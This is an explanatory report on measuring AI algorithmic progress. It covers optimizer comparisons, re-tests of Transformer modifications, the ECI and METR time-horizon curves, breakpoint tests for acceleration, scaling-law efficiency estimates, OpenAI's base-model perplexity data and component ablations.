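Softpick did train successfully at the larger size. It gained 0.9 percentage points at 1.2 billion weights, but this gain is less certain than it looks because the estimate of normal variation comes from only three baseline runs. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with those three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the strict threshold of 0.0026 for 19 tests. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each change, so some of the other changes may be better than they appeared.

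### Faster optimizers

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, although researchers have claimed that various rivals train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

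The researchers tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly helped, and repeating until no change clearly helped. They did this in full for several smaller training runs, then retuned only the sensitive settings for others. They used the pattern in the results to predict good settings for the largest models. They measured each optimizer's speed-up by estimating how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

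Much of the claimed advantage came from a weak baseline. Many earlier studies had copied an AdamW recipe with a poorly chosen learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Correcting that setting made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, models trained with Muon, a popular rival that adjusts whole matrices of weights together, averaged 66.98% on benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for models trained with AdamW.

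Wen and colleagues predict from the trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but imperfect tuning may have caused the decline in Muon's advantage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, provided that researchers adjusted the settings correctly as the models grew. Wen and colleagues used a full search to check their predicted settings at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from the best. They also note that Kimi K2, a much larger model, uses a version of Muon, though this doesn't tell us how much Muon helped.

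In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. AdEMAMix and MARS did best at the largest size tested, 720 million weights, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that Muon beat MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how much text the model processes between updates to its weights. Their own tests used at least 400,000 text fragments per update, while the most carefully tuned tests by Semenov and colleagues used no more than about 100,000. Results also depended on the length of training. At 720 million weights, SOAP, another rival, beat AdamW in shorter runs but lost in longer ones.

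The optimizers also show why published gains don't simply accumulate. Wen and colleagues list nine optimizers with claimed speed-ups of at least twofold. Most are alternatives to one another, so once a developer has adopted the best one, the others add little. Multiplying the nine claims together, which gives a 768-fold speed-up, would therefore overstate the combined gain.

### How to check a claimed improvement

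The mistakes in these studies suggest a procedure for judging a new method:

1. Start with a strong baseline. Run the best version of the old method instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.
2. Give both methods the same tuning budget. If the new one gets 50 trials to find good settings, the old one should get 50 too, and neither should use the test data.
3. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. For Zhao and colleagues, the standard deviation between baseline runs was about 0.2 percentage points, so a single result 0.2 points higher means very little.
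4. Train to the end. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers can swap places late in training, so an early lead may disappear.
5. Try several model sizes and amounts of data, and look at the trend. A gain that shrinks from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grow tenfold may be worth nothing at the frontier.
6. Measure what matters to the user. One change that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average benchmark score by 16 points. A method that needs fewer training steps may also make each step slower.

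Researchers disagree about the second step. Narang and colleagues argue that a really useful change should work without new settings. Wen and colleagues object that shared settings can be unfair, because the best value of one setting was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Equal tuning measures how good a method can be, while fixed settings measure how easy it is to use. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a demanding version of the fixed-settings test, used in the AlgoPerf competition, in which one set of settings has to work on nine different training tasks.

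Following the whole procedure takes a lot of computing time. In the work by Zhao and colleagues, one run at 1.2 billion weights took eight chips about 16 hours, and one at 3 billion took 16 chips about three days. Testing all 19 changes at both sizes with three seeds would take around 73,000 chip-hours before any tuning. This is the testing bottleneck from the theory of recombinant growth, and it helps explain why so many weak claims survive.

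### Why a high failure rate may not matter much

The stock of working methods can grow even if most proposed improvements fail. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the changes that did well in the tests by Narang and colleagues, are now part of the standard model that Semenov and colleagues used for their experiments. Later methods have to beat a baseline that already includes successes like these, so a high failure rate is partly a result of earlier progress.

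The field may need only a few successes a year to keep up its rate of progress. Earlier research put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2.8-fold a year. Three independent 1.4-fold improvements would provide about that much, as would eleven 1.1-fold improvements. Thousands of failed papers would not change the total, except through the effort they used up.

Researchers can also learn from failures. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon got worse relative to other optimizers as models grew. A revised version, D-Muon, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and it performed consistently at every size they tried. Re-tests also add to practical knowledge. The discovery that a better learning rate could make AdamW twice as fast weakened the case for rival optimizers, but it was a larger gain than any of them offered. AdamW is an old optimizer, but the discovery still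 added to the toolkit, which includes experimental know-how.

This defence works only if researchers learn why a method failed. Blalock and colleagues often couldn't tell from the pruning literature whether one method was better than another, so they learned little from the successes or the failures.

The growth of working methods also depends on how the success rate changes. NeurIPS submissions rose about 2.3-fold between 2020 and 2025. If the share containing a useful method had halved over that period, the number of useful methods would have risen by only 14%. The Transformer studies don't establish whether the success rate changed. In both 2021 and 2026, about 30% of the changes looked helpful before any correction for chance, but the studies used different measures and chose their changes in different ways. The evidence supports a growing stock of working methods, but it doesn't show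 how fast the stock is growing or whether that growth has sped up.

### Methods that companies keep secret

Public research also omits methods that AI companies keep secret. If companies always withheld the same share, public counts would be too low but would still give the right growth rate. If companies have become more secretive, the stock of methods has grown faster than public counts indicate. Suppose the number of published methods doubles from 100 to 200 while the secret share of all methods rises from 20% to 50%. The total then grows from 125 to 400, or 3.2-fold.

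A method known only inside one company adds less to the field than a published one, because other researchers can't build on it. Several companies may discover the same method separately, so adding up each company's secret methods would overstate the number of distinct ones. Outsiders can't count these methods, but the effects of any that work should still appear in the performance of the companies' models.

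## Testing whether capabilities have sped up

If researchers are finding working methods faster than before, whether or not they publish them, models should be improving faster. Unless capabilities have sped up, a growing stock of methods has little to explain.

Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to this test because models eventually score close to 100% and can't go higher. The ECI and METR's time horizon cover longer periods, and both rely on the same kind of curve.

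### How the two measures work

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the formula that Epoch AI uses to fit the ECI:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the two models are three units apart in ability.

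Epoch AI can observe only the scores, so it estimates the abilities, difficulties and α values together, choosing the combination that best reproduces the scores. This works because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much the two differ in difficulty, so models tested on only one of them can be placed on the same scale. But this overlap is thin, because most of the roughly 200 models in the index have results on only a minority of its roughly 50 benchmarks.

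Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving α. Epoch AI therefore has to set the scale's zero and unit, which it does by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

METR uses nearly the same formula but measures difficulty directly. The researchers behind *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* first timed human experts on a set of software and research tasks. They then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

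P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The odds of success fell from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks became about 11 times longer, so each doubling in length cut the odds by about a third. On that curve, the model would complete about 30% of 20-hour tasks.

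### Fitting one line and then two

A breakpoint test checks whether a series is better described by one straight line or by two lines with different slopes. Epoch AI ran one on ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025:

1. Keep only the models that set a new record. This left 17 points.
2. Fit one straight line through them by making the squared errors as small as possible.
3. Pick a possible break date and fit two lines that meet on that date. Repeat this for many dates and keep the one with the smallest errors. Epoch AI tried 5,000.
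4. Check whether the fit improved by more than the extra flexibility would explain. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can have the same slope.

The best break date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

For the last step, Epoch AI used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each number estimated from the data. Lower values are better. The two-line model has two extra numbers, a second slope and a break date, but it still had the lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and the lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). The difference in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of about 13 to 1. That ratio is probably a little too high, because searching through 5,000 dates gives more chances to fit noise than estimating an ordinary extra number does.

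Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data. The two-line model scored better in 90% of the resamples on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The results therefore favour a speed-up, but the estimates of its size and date are not very precise.

### Predicting models that the lines haven't seen

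A stricter test is to hide the most recent data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one predicts the hidden points better. Extra flexibility is no advantage here, since a curve that fits noise will usually predict badly.

The table of record-holders that Epoch AI published with its September 2026 data is enough for a simple version of this test. Eleven models set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and seven more followed by June 2026. A single line fitted to the first eleven rises by 12.3 points a year, while a line fitted to only the six reasoning models among them rises by 14.0 points a year.

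For the four hidden models released within six months of GPT-5, the typical error (root mean square) is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the reasoning line, which is hardly a difference. Over all seven hidden models, the errors are 3.0 and 1.2 points. The single line falls steadily behind because it averages the slow progress of 2023 with the faster progress that came later.

Epoch AI did this much more thoroughly in its April 2026 report. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. For each curve, it started with a short stretch of early data, predicted what came next, added one more observation and predicted again. It scored the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between records so that a burst of small releases wouldn't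 look like faster progress.

The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on the first three. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that split, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well. Epoch AI also used an approximate method, rather than a formal significance test, to decide which curves came close to the best.

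A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the speed-up seen elsewhere partly reflects what developers chose to train for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could have missed a modest change of pace.

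### Why the break comes before the first reasoning model

The two analyses seem to give different timings. The best break date in the first is April 2024, and its interval ends in August, before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September. On the face of it, this is evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

However, the first analysis requires its lines to meet, so a jump would appear as an earlier change in slope. In Epoch AI's September data, the trend for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, when the trend for other models stood at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the older rate. Extended backwards, the steeper line crosses the other in early February 2024. A test that allows no jump could therefore easily place the break in spring 2024 even if nothing changed until September that year.

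This makes reasoning models a plausible explanation. But in the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and also let models use more compute to answer each question, so the trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

### METR's doubling times

Time horizons also grow faster in recent data. METR (2026) revised its series in January, expanding the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and correcting some of the old ones. The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts:

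| First year included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revised figure for 2019 still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

The shorter doubling times suggest a speed-up, but they are based on fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, notes that METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 used only six data points. With the original tasks, the 95% interval for models since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps widely with the interval for the whole period, 162 to 223 days. The revised interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the whole-period interval. METR gives no interval for models since 2024.

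The trend also shifted when METR changed its tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The suite is weakest on long tasks, which now matter most. Only 31 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Even with the additional tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The series also has gaps because METR sometimes skips a release or measures it late, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

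### How endpoints turn a jump into a trend

People often judge the pace of AI by comparing two well-known models. The result depends a great deal on which two they choose. These are the average slopes between some of the record-holders in Epoch AI's table:

| From | To | Points gained | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.8 | 1.27 | 3.0 |
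| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 (December 2024) | 12.7 | 0.49 | 25.7 |
| o1 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.3 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 0.84 | 14.9 |

About a third of the whole gain came in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the size of the speed-up depends on whether those months fall before or after the point where the series is split. If the split is at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, progress becomes 5.5 times faster, rising from 3.0 to 16.5 points a year. If it is at o1, progress becomes only 1.4 times faster, rising from 9.3 to 13.4 points a year.

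The jump can also create a false slowdown. As of August 2025, the pace over the latest interval was 11.5 points a year, almost four times the pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the pace over the interval before it was 25.7, so someone who looked only at those two intervals might have concluded that AI progress was stalling.

The scores are uncertain as well. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so the first slope could be anything from about zero to 7 points a year. The increase from 11.5 to 14.9 between the last two slopes may not reflect a second acceleration, because the uncertainty in o1's score alone would allow a slope of 14 for the earlier period, and the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score would allow 11 for the later one.

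A single impressive model has the same problem. Todd discusses Claude Mythos, which appeared in spring 2026 and represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. Outsiders converted its score to the public ECI and got about 161, which is roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind the frontier and may have caught up, or it may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Todd concludes that one model should barely change the estimate of the trend.

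### Whether the scale has a meaningful unit

All these slopes assume that every ECI point is the same amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* traces the problem with this to the sigmoid, which assumes, without any measurement, that a rise from 50% to 73% is the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. In the paper behind the ECI, a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores about as well as the sigmoid.

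Minutes of human work aren't units of ability either. A later METR estimate puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The essay argues that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, so the logarithm of the horizon is probably closer to what we mean by ability. On that scale, the update was an advance of 1.3 doublings.

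This objection holds for ratios such as "nearly twice as fast", because stretching the top of the scale enough turns almost any steady rise into an acceleration.

Some of the evidence, though, depends only on which model is better, so it holds under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order. OpenAI released o1 ten weeks before GPT-4.5, the last record-holder among non-reasoning models. Yet o1 scored higher, at 142.7 to GPT-4.5's 137.6, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. The evidence for a jump is therefore stronger than the evidence for a steeper slope afterwards.

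### Whether the tests changed along with the models

Benchmark designers write new tests as models change so that they can distinguish between the current ones. After 2024 they produced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that this skewed the index towards the new models' strengths and made their progress look faster than it was.

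According to the essay, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have α values about 1.5 times as high as earlier ones, so the same gain in ability moves their scores further. In principle, the ECI corrects for this by estimating α for each benchmark. But the correction is reliable only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and real benchmarks follow it to varying degrees.

The higher α values may instead be an artifact of the data. Most of the test results come from fairly recent models, which may score near the maximum on old benchmarks, and a curve fitted mainly to scores near the maximum can look flat. The essay concedes this and calls its case far from conclusive.

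The speed-up may well be narrower than the word "capabilities" suggests, though the ECI alone can't show whether it is. Epoch AI partly agrees. The three metrics on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models with reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

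### Whether both series share the same flaw

The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of acceleration. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks, about a quarter of the total, with a set of longer ones. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks.

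A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so a small improvement on each step can produce a large improvement on the whole task. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like a speed-up once longer tasks start to determine the score. The ECI trend could have steepened for a similar reason, as newer reasoning benchmarks took over from older ones.

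WeirdML is a single benchmark throughout and shows no bend, which fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well. A better test would follow models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of long tasks. If the bend disappeared, the join between the two sets of tasks would be the likely cause. An artefact of that join can't easily explain why o1 beat a later non-reasoning model, since the ECI places both on the same scale.

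### Models that the public can't see

Public data leave out models that companies use only internally. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it stays the same, this shifts the trend line later without changing its slope. Public data understate the pace if the delay grows and overstate it if the delay shrinks.

Leaving out unreleased models can change the estimate. When METR added them to Anthropic's own index, the estimated speed-up since October 2025 rose from 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

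### Revenue, chip prices and expert impressions

Indirect indicators such as revenue avoid some problems with benchmarks but have problems of their own. Revenue is hard to game because customers pay only for something they find useful. The combined revenue of frontier companies has grown faster each year since 2024, and Todd reports that Anthropic's grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026. He doubts this can last, since there isn't enough compute to serve so many customers.

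Revenue can also accelerate while ability improves at a steady pace. A slight gain in reliability may turn a coding assistant from almost worthless into one worth buying for a whole company. Better products and customers' growing familiarity with them also speed up revenue growth.

The price of renting AI chips may also be a signal, because companies should be willing to pay more for a chip that can do more valuable work. Todd says that prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Faster progress could explain the rise, but so could a shortage of chips or a surge in demand for a few popular coding tools, and four months is too short a period to tell.

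In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, most machine-learning researchers said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, so the impression of acceleration is much older than reasoning models. The survey is weak evidence about the actual rate of progress, because people tend to remember recent advances better, and steady exponential growth also feels faster over time as the absolute gains get larger.

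Impressions of progress can contradict measurements. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the statistical model behind the ECI estimated that the later step was possibly twice as large. Sparse data on GPT-3 may have distorted that estimate. People may also have been less impressed by GPT-5 because they had already seen many models released in between.

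### The latest readings

In the ECI data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. The trend line for reasoning models predicted 162.0 for the model's release date, so public models showed no sign of a second increase in pace.

The time horizon is becoming harder to use. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is in the range where METR has few tasks and even fewer human timings. Todd estimated that Mythos would reach about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours. This measure might not show a further speed-up until METR adds harder tasks.

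If the ECI trend continues, a model that sets the record on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. A score well above that range would be evidence that progress has sped up again.

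## Separating better methods from more compute

Developers were buying more compute while progress in capabilities accelerated, so better methods may explain little of the acceleration. To separate the two effects, researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from data on past models.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

Most estimates start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and its training data:

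L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra error from a limited network and limited data. They shrink as N and D grow, and α and β determine how quickly.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, added the date to this formula. It assumes that better methods make a network behave as if it had more weights and more training data, and that both effects grow exponentially. Fitting the formula to past models shows how fast the "effective" number of weights and amount of data grew.

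Suppose the effective number of weights doubles every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12 months. Compute is proportional to their product, so their growth rates add up to 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8 doublings per month. Effective compute therefore doubles every eight months, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves in the same time. A year contains one and a half such periods, so the yearly gain is 2^1.5, or about 2.8-fold.

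Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that best predicted held-out models gave a similar midpoint of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6.

The estimate is imprecise partly because methods improved while compute grew. If every developer had quadrupled its compute each year, a formula containing only compute and one containing only the date would fit equally well. Researchers can distinguish the two only by using models that break the pattern, such as small recent ones.

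Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the fall in loss. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. More compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better methods for 5–40%. The share for methods fell over time, from about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. It fell because spending on compute grew so fast, and there is no clear sign that methods improved more slowly in the later period.

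### Why later estimates are higher

An issue of Epoch AI's newsletter collects later estimates, most of them higher. One comes from Epoch AI's work on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the framework behind the ECI. It combines benchmark scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the rise in capability compute can explain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used a statistical model. Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated *catch-up* progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once one developer has reached it.

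| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Rosetta Stone, main approach | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Rosetta Stone, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Rosetta Stone, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

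Most of the ranges are 95% intervals, but Scher's is an 80% interval and the one for direct observation is just the spread of the individual estimates.

Catch-up estimates can be much higher than estimates of progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if the compute used to train the large model is left out. Distillation also doesn't help a developer build a model better than any that exists.

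The estimates also measure performance differently. Ho and colleagues used loss on fixed texts and counted only gains from pre-training. The later estimates use benchmarks, so they include some gains from post-training and perhaps some from training aimed at the benchmarks.

The direct way to measure improvement in methods is to choose a level of capability and track how fast the training compute of models that reach it falls. With sparse data, this can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 5¹²-fold in a year, or about 240-million-fold. The two companies' methods probably differed already, so this rate reflects a gap between developers rather than progress over time.

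The statistical models have a related weakness, because they assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. According to the newsletter, Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. The bias could go either way. The statistical models underestimate the contribution of compute relative to methods if small AI models tend to enter the data only when they are unusually good, but overestimate it if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods.

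Estimates that agree may not support each other, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are for the compute needed to train a model, and the third is for the cost of running one, which distillation can cut without improving the best models.

The newsletter's own best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold per year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The newsletter describes that figure as hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

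### Whether any estimate shows a rising rate

The threefold estimate from 2024 and the higher ones from 2025 don't show that efficiency is growing faster, because they measure different things and each averages over several years. Evidence that the rate has risen would have to come from within a single dataset.

Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up by letting the rate of progress change once, and tested the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the date of the change. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but for the other dates it was usually only slightly faster. They concluded that the data don't provide strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The test was too weak to rule out a modest one, and its data end in 2023, before reasoning models.

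The main evidence for more recent years is indirect. Epoch AI's newsletter observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so methods or data must have contributed. It suggests that efficiency gains may have sped up as developers did more post-training, but developers publish too little about their post-training compute to estimate a trend.

### OpenAI's record of its own models

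On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released measurements of how well its base models, meaning models after pre-training only, predict text they haven't seen. Leading companies rarely release such measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the results and proposes the measure as a common way to compare developers and set safety standards.

*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. If a model gives three fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 before seeing them, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely fragments.

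OpenAI's figures give the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The early trend averages one large step and a long plateau. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop as large as three and a half years of decline on the early trend line. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The fall in 2026 could therefore be another large step instead of a lasting change in pace, and less than a year of data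 is too little to tell which.

OpenAI's models kept improving during the plateau. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove its gains for 18 months. The capability measures rose faster during this same period. In 2026, base models improved much faster, but the public ECI data showed no second acceleration up to September. Base-model loss is therefore a poor guide to overall capability over a year or two, though the ECI may still rise faster as developers build on the newer base models.

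The series doesn't separate methods from compute either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. That explanation doesn't separate the contribution of research from that of compute.

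Converting the fall in loss into effective compute also requires knowing the irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for its codebase. Suppose the loss above that floor shrinks with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers on web text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then be equivalent to using about seven times as much compute if the floor is zero, and about 130 times as much if it is 0.5.

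Two measurement problems could also affect the shape of the curve. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into fragments. If the new fragments are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a model with the same ability gets a worse score. That could have made the plateau after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, though it wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

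Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text, split into fragments the same way, and reported 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If other developers publish results for a whole series of their base models, it will be easier to tell whether base models improved faster in 2026 across the industry or mainly at OpenAI, which had fallen behind on pre-training.

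### Measuring methods one at a time

Researchers can estimate the combined gain from all methods using historical data, but experiments show more clearly which ones mattered. Gundlach and colleagues ran *ablations* on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, often an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

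| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer, SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original method | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05-fold |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the components reversed at once. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. Compared with the type of network that came before it, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the predicted 21.7 times.

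They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the experiment would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Even with rough figures from other research for better data, better ways of dividing text and another design change, the total is below 100-fold. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over the period, which leaves the rest unexplained.

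### Two methods that gain more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the missing gain to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute.

One was the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to Transformers, which were introduced in 2017. An LSTM reads text one fragment at a time and keeps a running summary, so information from far back has to survive many updates. A Transformer uses attention, which lets each fragment draw directly on any earlier one. During training it can also process all the fragments in a passage at once, which makes better use of parallel chips.

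Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's loss above the floor by about 19%, but the LSTM's by only 14%, so the gap widens as models grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. By contrast, the post-2017 components barely changed how quickly loss fell as compute grew.

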